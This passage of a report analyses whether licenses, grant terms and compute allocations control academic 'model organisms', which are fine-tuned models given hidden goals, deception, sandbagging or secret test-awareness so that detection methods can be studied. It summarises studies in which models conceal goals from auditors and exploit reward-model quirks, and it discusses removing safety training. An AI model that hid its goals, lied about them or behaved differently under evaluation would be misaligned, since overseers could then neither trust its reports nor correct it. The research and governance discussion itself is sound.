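# Grant terms, compute allocations and model licenses as controls on academic model derivatives

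## What an academic model derivative is and who can set conditions on it

An academic model derivative is an AI model that a university researcher makes by changing or building on a model someone else published. Most derivatives are harmless, such as a general model adapted to medical questions or to a language its developer neglected. A few are harmful by design. Safety researchers train models to lie, hide a goal or underperform on tests, because a method for detecting such behavior has to be tested on a model that does it. Whoever supplied the original model, funding or computing power may have attached conditions to this work. Those conditions may or may not still apply when the finished model is stored or released to the public.

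### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further without the developer knowing. Academic derivatives exist because some developers post their weights for anyone to download.

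Llama 3.3 70B, released by Meta in December 2024, has 70 billion weights. Meta's download page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, reports that training took 7.0 million hours of processor time and more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Hardly any university group could repeat that, so researchers take the finished file as their base model and fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose.

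"Base model" here means the published model from which a researcher starts. Specialists often use the term more narrowly, for a model not yet trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.3 has no public version of that kind, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry. The version Meta published descends from the earlier Llama 3.1 70B, so a student who starts from Llama 3.3 is already working on a derivative.

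Researchers usually fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For each weight matrix W being adapted, with d rows and k columns, the researcher trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r, the rank, is small. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. Llama 3.3 70B contains matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67 million numbers each. At rank 64, B and A together contain only about one million numbers for each such matrix.

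The trained additions together make up an adapter. One published example, auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, is a 3.31-gigabyte file that modifies a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which takes up roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An adapter only works with its base model, so the recipient has to load the two together or add them and save the sum as a full-size merged model. The recipient can also scale the addition. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use this to blend a modified model back toward its original, which with an adapter requires changing only one setting. A merged model is built from the developer's own weights, while an adapter contains none of them, so it matters how each license defines a derivative.

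### Why anyone trains a harmful model on purpose

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad property so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in a similar way.

The case for making academic model derivatives is mostly that they provide known answers against which researchers can test their methods. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that language models can recognize a test and behave differently in it. Developers usually look for this by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Other methods read the model's internal state, but nobody could score them, because nobody knew on which prompts the unwritten recognition had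 occurred. The team, based in Tübingen, therefore trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to keep the recognition out of its reasoning. The team then used the sign as the label for testing ten simple classifiers, 22 readouts of a second kind and a third method that describes internal states in words. None of them recovered the label reliably, even though the setting was in several respects an easy one.

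Concealed goals raise the same difficulty. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those quirks, and finally to keep quiet about doing so. Afterwards, an automated interrogator got almost no admissions out of the model, even when it had been given the secret. The team published the model and its training data as a testbed for other people's methods.

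*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later released a larger set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Two of its authors list the University of Freiburg among their affiliations. An AI investigator identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best added tool. A technique meant to push the models toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. This would have been hard to learn from models whose hidden behaviors were not already known.

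Model organisms can also give misleading results. When Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University examined 80 adapters from one published set, the models' general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's on the team's scale, and the naturalness of their written reasoning had fallen to 46.7%. After retraining, one common tool for reading a model's internals tended to improve most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. Detection results may therefore depend on how well the test model was built. The team could learn this only because the group that made the adapters had released its files.

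Such models are often not very dangerous. The concealed objective in the 2025 Llama organism, for example, shows up as needless decimal places and unprompted film recommendations. The term "hazardous derivative" is better reserved for a derivative that could cause serious harm if someone misused it, leaked it or deployed it by mistake. The clinical models that Wang and colleagues trained and released come closer to that. One favors low doses for Asian patients, and a software firm that used it without reading the paper could hurt somebody.

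### From training run to stranger's hard drive

A derivative can go through five stages: training, storage, sharing with named people, public release, and reuse by strangers. Many derivatives are stored but never shared.

Training leaves intermediate files as well as the final one. A project run in three steps, like the 2025 Llama replication, produces an adapter at each step, and the intermediate versions already have the bad behavior. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) of ACCESS, a US program that allots time on academic supercomputers, requires users to back up their own data, so a careful user will soon have another copy of the weights on a second machine with different rules.

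When sharing a model with named people, such as a co-author, a reviewer or a group abroad that asked for it, the sender knows the recipient and can obtain a promise before sending anything. A public release gives up both. It usually means an upload to Hugging Face, the main website for exchanging models, where the account auditing-agents lists 154 models and 53 datasets. Deleting a file there doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

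Strangers often reuse released models, and most of the visible cases so far involve other researchers. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the released Llama organism and the unmodified model 22 yes-or-no questions, as part of a test of whether such models can report reliably on themselves. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tried its detector on seven adapters published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One of them answers mathematics questions incorrectly in English and correctly in Spanish.

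A listing dated January 15, 2026 on the commercial host Featherless offers a 70-billion-weight model named *introspection-auditing/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty*. It gives the developer, funding and intended uses as unknown. Someone who knows the field could easily guess the model's origin, because PRISM-4 is the fictional assistant that the *AuditBench* models play and secret loyalty is one of their hidden behaviors.

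### Conditions on use, possession and transfer

Conditions on use limit what people do with the weights, conditions on possession cover whether they may have the weights and how they keep them, and conditions on transfer govern giving the weights to someone else. Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 include an example of each: a list of forbidden uses, a duty to delete the model when the license ends, and a duty to give the next recipient a copy of the license. Lawyers call a term a flow-down clause if it requires the recipient to impose the same conditions on the next recipient.

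The distinction matters because someone can behave well under one heading and badly under another. A student may run a deceptive model only in closed experiments, which harms nobody, but keep it in a folder that the whole department can open. A rule about use doesn't cover how the model is stored. That requires a storage condition, which is a term on where the weights are kept, how the holder secures them, who may open them or when they must be deleted. Likewise, a researcher can store an adapter securely for three years and then post it publicly on the day the paper appears.

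### Who makes the promise, and to whom

Conditions on a derivative come from three sources: the base model's license, the terms of the grant, and the rules for using the computer.

A person or institution that takes a model under a license makes a promise to its developer. For Llama, clicking "I Accept" or simply using or distributing the model is enough to make that promise. In return, Meta gives permission, which it can withdraw, but it has no technical control over a downloaded copy. Meta states in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what users put into the model or get out of it. It can also relax its terms, and on the same page it invites researchers whose plans are forbidden or unclear under those terms to write in for a case-by-case decision. Under a permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0, the recipient promises little beyond keeping attribution and notices, so how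 much control a license gives the developer depends largely on which base model the student chooses.

A grant recipient promises the funder to do the described work on the agreed terms. If the recipient doesn't, the funder can withhold the next payment or the next grant. Support also comes in kind, and one project can have several suppliers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) acknowledges the UK AI Security Institute for access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and OpenAI and Anthropic for credits to use their models. It also lists the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as a supporter of the team's organization, Geodesic Research, and Meridian Cambridge as the organization's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established body that receives and administers money for a project, so the people who do the training may not be the ones answerable to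 the funder.

An allocation is an award of computing time on a shared machine for a described project. Users agree to keep to that project and to the machine's acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. The operator can suspend their accounts or cancel their remaining hours, so it has much more control during training than after the researcher has copied the model file elsewhere. Some work on misbehaving models runs on public machines: *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also credits Isambard for its computation. Operators may also favor openness. ACCESS, for example, awards time for "open research intended for publication". A university cluster works in much the same way, except that its operator is the researcher's own institution.

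The university is often the party bound by the terms, even when a student trains the model. Funders generally make research grants to institutions because they have accounts, auditors and a legal existence that a laboratory or research group lacks. The institution passes the terms on to its staff and students through its own rules. Binding the institution is also practical because a doctoral student leaves after a few years, and the model's weights may remain in storage for much longer.

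It is less clear whom a model license binds. Meta's definition of the licensee covers an employer only if the person accepting has legal authority to bind it, and few students have that authority. In answering a question about companies, Meta treats the license as extending to the company and covering employees for their work there. It is far from obvious how this applies to doctoral students, who are employees in some countries but not in others. Under ACCESS's computing rules, by contrast, each user accepts the policy personally and renews the acceptance every 12 months, while the principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, answers for everyone they add to it.

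### The test case

A single academic project can be subject to grant terms, a compute allocation and a model license. For example, a doctoral student wants to test whether current detection methods can find a goal that a model conceals. The student downloads Llama 3.3 70B, clicks to accept Meta's license, and fine-tunes an adapter that gives the model a goal and makes it deny having one. A philanthropic safety fund pays for the study through a grant to the university, and a national supercomputer provides the training time under a project allocation. The finished adapter is a few gigabytes in size and is stored on the university's cluster. The student now wants to post it publicly so that other groups can check the results and try their own methods.

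This is close to what Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did in 2025, except for the university setting and the sources of funding and compute. The project is ordinary, and the student has good scientific reasons for wanting to publish.

By the day of the upload, the training hours have been used, so the supercomputer's operator can withhold little except future time. The fund may have one payment left to make, or none. Meta's license still applies to the base model, but Meta has probably never heard of the student. The university, which answers to the fund, has the most direct control over the file because it owns the disk and can discipline the student. But it may not have promised anyone that it would use that control.

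## What base-model licenses require of a derivative

Meta's license probably allows the doctoral student to publish the deceptive adapter. Its conditions mostly concern labels and paperwork, and its list of forbidden uses restricts what people do with Llama much more than what they build from it. A US nonprofit wrote a stricter license that forbids releasing any derivative, while recent open models from Google and Meta itself come with almost no conditions.

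### The Llama license, clause by clause

The student's base model is covered by Meta's Llama 3.3 license. Apart from names and dates, the license has the same text as the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), the latest in the series.

The license lets the licensee use, copy, modify and distribute the "Llama Materials" worldwide and free of charge, and create derivative works of them. The Llama Materials are Meta's model and documentation, and any portion of them. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, but no university has close to that many. The license doesn't define "derivative works", so the term's meaning depends on copyright law, and how that law treats a file of trained weights is unsettled. A later clause makes the licensee the owner of the derivative works it creates, subject to Meta's ownership of the original, so as between Meta and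 the student, the student owns the adapter.

Anyone who distributes the Llama materials, a derivative work or a product containing them must include a copy of the license and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Copies of Meta's own files also need a one-line copyright notice. In its guidance, Meta accepts a statement in the first few sentences of an announcement as prominent, but not a mention on the last page of a four-page article.

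The naming rule covers more than the display rule. Anyone who uses Llama, or text that Llama produced, to create, train, fine-tune or improve an AI model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama", even if the model contains none of Meta's weights. The student could comply with "Llama-3.3-concealed-goal", which hints at the danger, but also with "Llama-research-helper", from which a stranger could learn only where the model came from.

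Meta's license incorporates its acceptable use policy by reference, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of the license. Licensees agree not to use Llama, "or allow others to use" it, for the listed purposes, but they don't have to write those prohibitions into an agreement with the next recipient. Meta relies instead on the rule that anyone who uses Llama accepts its license. Somebody who downloads the student's adapter has to load Llama 3.3 to run it, and so has their own agreement with Meta. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, nonetheless reproduces Meta's prohibitions with Bode's name in place of Llama 2's, which makes clear that they apply to the derivative.

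Meta may terminate the license if the licensee breaches any term. The license also ends if the licensee sues anyone on the ground that Llama infringes the licensee's intellectual property. When the license ends, the licensee must delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. The clause doesn't mention derivative works. Read literally, it would make the student delete Llama 3.3 but not the adapter, although the adapter does nothing without a base model that the student no longer has permission to use. The clause more likely covers a merged model. Low-rank adaptation usually leaves some of the original matrices unchanged, so the merged file still contains long stretches of Meta's weights, which are hard to describe as anything but a "portion" of the original.

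University lawyers may worry more about the indemnity, which requires the licensee to cover Meta against any third party's claim arising from the licensee's use or distribution of the Llama Materials. If a released derivative hurt somebody who then sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its costs from whoever had accepted the license. The clause gives the student's institution a reason to ask about a release, though it doesn't prevent one.

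### What Meta changed between Llama 2 and Llama 4

Meta has issued a new license or policy with each version, and the version a researcher starts from determines which rules apply.

| Version | May outputs train other models? | Does the policy ban removing safety measures? | Does Meta withhold multimodal models from EU licensees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | No | No | No |
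| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes, under a "Llama" name | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Yes, under a "Llama" name | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | Yes, under a "Llama" name | Yes | Yes, though the model is text-only |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Yes, under a "Llama" name | Yes | Yes |

The Llama 3 license barred licensees from using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 3 and its derivatives. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that Meta removed this clause in July 2024. The change matters to safety researchers, who often train one model on documents written by another. Since Llama 3.1, the license has allowed a student to use Llama to write training documents for a Qwen model, but the student must give the resulting model a name that begins with "Llama".

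Meta also changed one verb in the redistribution terms with Llama 3.1. The Llama 3 duties applied to a product, including another AI model, that "uses" the Llama Materials, but from Llama 3.1 onward they apply to one that "contains" them. An adapter uses Llama but contains none of its weights, so the change weakened Meta's claim that the duties cover an adapter on its own.

The exclusion for the European Union first appeared with Llama 3.2, in the acceptable use policy that accompanies Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). For multimodal models, which process images or other media as well as text, Meta doesn't grant the license rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. They therefore have no permission to copy or modify these models, which is a stronger barrier than any condition on releasing a derivative.

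In the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn asked whether the EU exclusion covered Llama 3.3 70B, and Meta's representative replied that the model is text-only. A student in Freiburg can therefore retrain it. The same student could not retrain a Llama 4 model under Meta's license, because those models accept images. Meta lets EU residents work with multimodal models on behalf of an employer based elsewhere. Its examples of such employers are all companies, and it's unclear whether a European university is itself a "company" that the clause excludes.

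### Does the acceptable use policy forbid a deceptive model?

The Llama 3.3 policy forbids using the model to "intentionally deceive or mislead others". Meta's examples are fraud and disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, passing off machine-written text as human, and fake reviews. All of these are things a person does to other people with text. A student who trains a model to deny having a goal, and describes it accurately to everyone who receives it, hasn't deceived anybody. The natural reading is that researchers may build a Llama that deceives as long as they don't use it to deceive people. Meta has used the same heading and examples since Llama 2.

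That reading has some weak points. The prohibition extends to uses "related to" the examples, which is loose wording. Meta's guidance also defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that is intended to mislead "or does". Under that definition, a model's lie could count even if the researcher meant no harm, for instance if volunteers in an experiment believed it and nobody corrected them afterwards. The licensee also promises not to "allow others" to use Llama for forbidden purposes. Because the same agreement expressly permits redistribution, it would be odd to treat every public release as consent to whatever others do with it, though the wording might seem to cover posting a dangerous adapter publicly.

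The policy prohibits failing to disclose "any known dangers of your AI system" to end users. The student knows the adapter lies, because it was designed to, so the student probably has to put a plain warning on the download page. This is the closest the Llama terms come to a safety condition on publishing a model organism.

The policy also bans creating or generating malicious code, even if no one else ever sees it, so a researcher whose model organism is trained to insert security holes into software could breach it during a closed experiment. The rule on discrimination concerns the actual provision of employment, credit, housing and other essential services. If someone built a biased clinical model like Wang and colleagues' on Llama 3.3, a clinic that used it would probably break the rule, but the researchers who trained it probably would not.

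The ban on removing safety measures causes more difficulty. It first appears in the Llama series in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, where licensees agree not to take or facilitate any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The Llama 3.3 policy and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeat the clause. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* don't contain it, and neither does the policy on the download page for *Llama 3.1 8B*. Meta's policy for Chameleon, another of its models, has a version without the word "intentionally".

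A licensee can break this rule without harming or deceiving anyone. A researcher who trains Llama 3.3 to stop refusing dangerous requests, in order to measure what it can then do, seems to break it even if the work never leaves the laboratory. Publishing the result would seem to facilitate the same thing for others.

The concealed-goal adapter is a harder case. Meta says it trained Llama 3.3 partly with human feedback to make it helpful and safe, but it doesn't define "safety measure". If the term covers all of that training, teaching the model to lie about its goals removes part of a safety measure. If it covers only refusals and filters, an adapter that leaves those intact is allowed. The narrower meaning seems more likely, since almost any fine-tuning disturbs the original training and Meta plainly wants people to fine-tune. A cautious student could avoid the question by starting from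 Llama 3.1 70B, whose policy lacks the safety-measure clause, but Meta no longer offers that model through its own download process and directs people to Llama 3.3 instead.

None of the Llama policies exempts research. Meta lists research as an intended use of Llama 3.3 on the model card, a descriptive document published alongside the model, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study comparing developers' policies, notes that model cards have no legal force. Meta also offers to consider researchers' requests case by case. That offer would be pointless if research were already exempt, so a student who wants certainty has to email a request.

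### How Google, BigScience and AI2 pass restrictions on

Meta relies mainly on a direct agreement with each user. Several other developers oblige whoever shares a derivative to bind the next person.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to Gemma models released before Gemma 4. They contain a complete flow-down clause, under which anyone who distributes one of those models or a derivative must include Google's use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in the agreement with the recipient. The distributor must also tell later users about the restrictions, supply a copy of Google's terms, mark the files it has changed and add a short notice. The distributor may add its own terms if they don't conflict with Google's, so a student could release a Gemma organism for research use only.

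Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower than Meta's on deception and stricter on safety. It forbids people to "generate and distribute" content intended to mislead, so it does not cover deceptive outputs that stay in the laboratory. It also prohibits attempts to circumvent safety filters and intentionally driving Gemma or a derivative to violate the policy. The latter prohibition covers much of the work on model organisms, such as training Gemma to write phishing emails whenever a trigger word appears. The policy makes an exception for scientific purposes only in its clause on sexually explicit content, which makes it hard to argue that an unwritten exception applies elsewhere.

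BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, took a similar approach in its OpenRAIL-M license. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. Any developer can adopt the text for its own models, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used an adapted version. The license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in any agreement that governs it. According to the drafters, this is the only condition on redistribution, so people can otherwise choose whatever license they like for the derivative.

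A distributor must also require its own users to comply. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the drafting, describes a hypothetical case in which a company improves a BigScience model and a user harasses somebody with the improved version. The critic could not tell from the text whether the victim, the company or BigScience could sue. BigCode, which wrote a related license, says that the permission itself depends on complying with the restrictions, which may matter in court. BigCode also lets people share modified models under a license of their choice, provided it includes suitable use conditions and doesn't contradict the restrictions.

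The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle, classifies each model or dataset it releases under its ImpACT licenses as low, medium or high risk, which determines what recipients may share. Recipients may share low-risk material and anything they make from it. They may share derivatives of medium-risk material, but not the material itself. They may not share high-risk material or its derivatives.

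AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) requires researchers who release a derivative to pass on its use restrictions. Before the release, they must also explain the derivative's purpose to AI2 in a short form called a Derivative Impact Report, and AI2 may publish their answers. Neither Meta nor Google asks for advance notice of a derivative. AI2's restrictions cover uses such as military weapons, surveillance and undisclosed machine-written text, but include no general ban on deception or on removing safety training.

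AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) limits the original and every derivative to the licensee's internal use, and AI2 keeps ownership of the derivatives. A co-author at another university would count as a third party, so the student could not send them the adapter or post it publicly.

However, AI2 assigns the risk class to the material it supplies, and the class stays the same even if a recipient modifies that material. Someone could train a low-risk model into a dangerous one and still release it on the low-risk terms. For a model organism, the class is based on the wrong model, since the base model is usually harmless and the researcher adds the hazard.

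It's unclear how much the ImpACT licenses still matter. The texts are on AI2's website, and Hugging Face hosts at least one model that users can access only after accepting the medium-risk version. Google's drafting approach has lasted better. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* apply the same structure, including a separate list of restricted uses, to a family of health models.

### Adapters, difference files, merged models and distilled models

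These duties apply only if what the student shares is a derivative. The student could share the same trained behavior in several forms, and the licenses treat those forms differently.

A merged model clearly falls under the Llama, Gemma and ImpACT terms because it modifies the original model and includes much of it.

The student might instead publish only the adapter or a difference file. To make a difference file, the student subtracts the base weights W from the retrained weights W′, giving D = W′ − W. The recipient adds D to a separate copy of W to recover the retrained model. With low-rank adaptation, D is the product of the adapter's matrices B and A, so the adapter and the difference file hold the same information but differ greatly in size.

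Google counts any modification to Gemma, and any work "based on" it, as a derivative, which clearly covers both files. AI2's definition includes all modifications to a model and lists "the 'diff'" as an example. But the license first describes derivatives as things derived from its material within the meaning of US copyright law, so a lawyer could still argue that a file containing none of the original weights is not a derivative.

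It is easier to argue under the Llama license that the redistribution duties don't cover an adapter uploaded on its own. An adapter doesn't contain any Llama Materials, so the duties apply only if it is a "derivative work", a term Meta left undefined. Even then, the uploader must supply the license "with any such Llama Materials", and the upload includes none. The naming rule is harder to avoid because it depends on how someone made the model, not on what the file contains, though one could still argue that an adapter is only part of an AI model. To comply, the student only has to add a name, a sentence and a text file, so there is little reason to test the point. The uncertainty would matter more if Meta ever wanted to enforce the license against someone.

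Google and AI2 count a model trained on another model's outputs as a derivative if the developer transferred patterns from the original to make the new model perform similarly, even though the new model contains no part of the original. This purpose test excludes much of what safety researchers do. For example, a student might have an older Gemma model write false documents and train a Qwen model on them to give it a hidden goal. The student isn't trying to make Qwen perform like Gemma, so the result probably isn't a Gemma derivative and Google's restrictions probably don't apply to it. If Llama 3.3 had written the documents, Meta's naming rule would apply whatever the student's purpose. Meta says such a model doesn't need the "Built with Llama" label, however, because it might not contain Llama at all.

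### Storage, deletion and release

None of the Llama, Gemma or ImpACT licenses requires the holder to keep weights on a secure machine, limit who can open them, encrypt them or record who has copied them. A student who left the deceptive adapter in a folder open to the whole department would not breach their terms by doing so, unless the folder was also open to outsiders and the license restricted sharing. The licenses do require the holder to delete material after termination, but they differ on whether this includes the derivative.

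| License | What the holder must do when the license ends | Release of a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 4 | Delete Meta's model and documentation | Allowed, with a copy of the license, a label and a "Llama" name |
| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Delete the model and all derivatives | Allowed, if an enforceable agreement carries Google's use restrictions |
| ImpACT, low risk | Delete AI2's material and stop using any derivative that breaks the use restrictions | Allowed, with the restrictions passed on and a report to AI2 |
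| ImpACT, high risk | Delete AI2's material and stop using any derivative that breaks the use restrictions | Forbidden |
| Apache 2.0 | Nothing comparable | Allowed, with notices |

Google's deletion clause is the most demanding. If Google ends a researcher's rights, the researcher must destroy both the base model and the model organism, including every backup copy they control. AI2 must first give notice and allow 30 days to fix the problem. If the breach concerned the use restrictions, AI2 may afterwards name the violator publicly. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", although it has no obvious way to do so once someone has downloaded the weights.

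All these duties begin with a breach. A researcher who follows the rules can keep a hazardous derivative indefinitely.

Of the licenses in the table, only the high-risk ImpACT license prohibits release outright. The OpenRAIL-M license allows it, subject to use restrictions. Terms from the AI company InstaDeep can even require release. They forbid people to license or resell copies of its models, and they allow models distilled from the outputs only if those models are non-commercial and open-sourced under the same license. A researcher who used those outputs to make a hazardous model might not comply if they kept it private. The clause makes sense as a way of keeping science open, but its drafters were presumably not thinking about derivatives that ought to stay private.

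### The shift to permissively licensed base models

Apache 2.0 is the usual permissive license for open models. Its redistribution clause requires people to include a copy of the license, mark each changed file and keep existing credits. It has no use restrictions to pass on to derivatives. If the student had started from a model under Apache 2.0 or the shorter MIT license, neither would have required a warning that the adapter lies.

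In 2026 Google and Meta both adopted Apache 2.0 for new models. *Gemma 4* (2026), Google's April 2 announcement, introduced the first Gemma models under that license. Google presented the change as a way to let people build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Four months later, Meta released a 30-billion-weight model under the same license, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology organization OpenUK, called it "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective" in Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026). Brock also pointed out that Meta had released only the weights, without the training data or code.

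Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, strongly recommends that developers deploy the model with additional guardrails but does not require them to. Meta's staff assessed the model's chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and judged each to be moderate or lower. Under a permissive license, this kind of assessment is nearly all the control the original developer has, because after release Meta has no use policy to enforce against a dangerous derivative.

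It's hard to tell how many academic derivatives carry use restrictions. A permissive license on a new model doesn't change the terms on derivatives of earlier ones. By the day it announced Gemma 4, Google had counted more than 100,000 Gemma variants and over 400 million downloads, all based on earlier Gemma models that it had not released under Apache 2.0. These figures give a rough idea of how much the old terms still cover, but they don't separate researchers from companies and hobbyists.

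A student starting today could build a concealed-goal adapter on Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4, whose licenses require little more than notices. But a group that wants results directly comparable with those from the 56 *AuditBench* models has to start from Llama 3.3 and accept Meta's policy, including its clause on safety measures.

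## Whether a license condition can be enforced against a researcher

A developer has two possible claims against a researcher who breaks a license condition. One is copyright infringement, for copying the weights without valid permission, and the other is breach of contract, for breaking a promise. In the United States the copyright claim looks weak, because trained weights may not be protected by copyright. The contract claim is stronger, but it works only against people who agreed to the license.

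Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, made a detailed case for doubting both claims. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Lemley a law professor at Stanford. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers probably have no copyright in their model weights.
2. A developer without a copyright cannot treat a broken license condition as infringement.
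3. Copyright law also overrides some contracts that try to recreate copyright where none exists.
4. A contract that survives binds only the people who made it, and open models soon reach people who never made one.

They conclude that such terms are mostly unenforceable, though some narrow rules on responsible use might hold up against a user who actually agreed to them. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that there was still no settled precedent on copyright in weights in August 2026. By that paper's count, 17.8% of models carry a custom license with use restrictions and another 3.4% are Gemma models with a separate use policy, so enforceability matters for about one model in five.

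### Whether anyone owns the weights

US copyright protects only works with a human author. In March 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the picture and the machine decides how to carry it out. The Office therefore refuses to register purely machine-made works. According to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), the Supreme Court left that position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

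Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Meta's engineers chose the data and the method, but an automated process set each of Llama's 70 billion weights. The Copyright Act also excludes processes and methods of operation from protection, and weights do little except determine how a computer turns an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar problems in Canadian and EU law.

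Meta could reply that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, from copying, even though a program generates it automatically and hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas model weights are not translated from anything a human wrote. This distinction seems right, but a judge might still hesitate to hold that anyone may freely copy a file that cost so much to make. No court has yet had to decide the question.

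Meta might instead claim copyright in material related to the weights. The training data could count as a protected compilation, but only if its selection was creative, and taking nearly everything on the internet is not creative. The software that runs the model is probably protected, but other programs can load the same weights. A developer could even write its own text, train the model to memorize it, and claim copyright in the memorized passages. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this in court, because it would be agreeing with authors suing AI companies, who argue that models contain copies of their works.

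### Whether a fine-tuned model is a derivative work

Even if a court found that copyright protects Llama, Meta would still have to show that the student's file is a derivative work. US courts generally require such a work to be substantially similar to the original. A merged model should meet that test easily, but an adapter, which contains none of Meta's weights, might not.

Meta's best precedent may be *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that player-made levels for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D* infringed the game's copyright. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for which pieces of art to show and where. An adapter is also a set of instructions for altering something the recipient already has. However, the court relied on the levels' telling new stories about the game's hero, like unauthorized sequels, and an adapter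 doesn't continue a story. On balance, an adapter posted without the base model probably isn't a derivative work under copyright law.

A contract can define "derivative" more broadly than the Copyright Act does, as Google's terms for older Gemma models do, and someone who agreed to the contract can't avoid that definition by citing the Act. But the broader definition doesn't expand Google's copyright, so Google can't enforce it against someone who never agreed to the terms.

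### Conditions, covenants and model trains

A license term can be either a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so someone who ignores it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise the licensee makes in return for that permission. A licensee who breaks it still has permission to copy and owes, at most, compensation for breach of contract.

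The leading US case is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the code without the notices that the project's Artistic License required. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* explains that if the notice rule was a covenant, Jacobsen would have to prove a financial loss, which is hard for software that costs nothing.

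The court held that the rule was a condition. The Artistic License granted permissions "provided that" the user met certain requirements, and courts generally read those words as creating a condition, according to Campbell (2008). The judges also accepted that people who give software away have interests worth protecting. These include telling later users where the software came from and making sure they receive the license with it (Stanford CIS, 2008).

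Apache 2.0 uses the same phrase, "provided that", for its notice requirements. Meta mostly used other wording for Llama. Its redistribution terms use "you shall", and it wrote that use of Llama "must" follow the acceptable use policy, which reads more like a list of promises. Some courts presume against the licensor. Under New York law, according to Brooks Pierce, a contract term is a covenant unless the text shows otherwise. It may therefore matter that BigCode describes the permission itself as depending on compliance with its use restrictions.

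Even a well-drafted license condition can't always be enforced through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which Henderson and Lemley also cite, the court held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the breach is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Posting a merged Llama model without a copy of the license has that connection, but using a lawfully downloaded model to defraud someone probably doesn't, because the wrong is the fraud. So even if Meta has a copyright, its labeling rules are easier to enforce through copyright than its safety rules.

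### When the weights contain other people's works

Several recent rulings concern a different copyright, held by the people whose works developers used for training. If a model contains copies of those works, anyone who copies the model may infringe that copyright, even if the model's developer permitted the copying.

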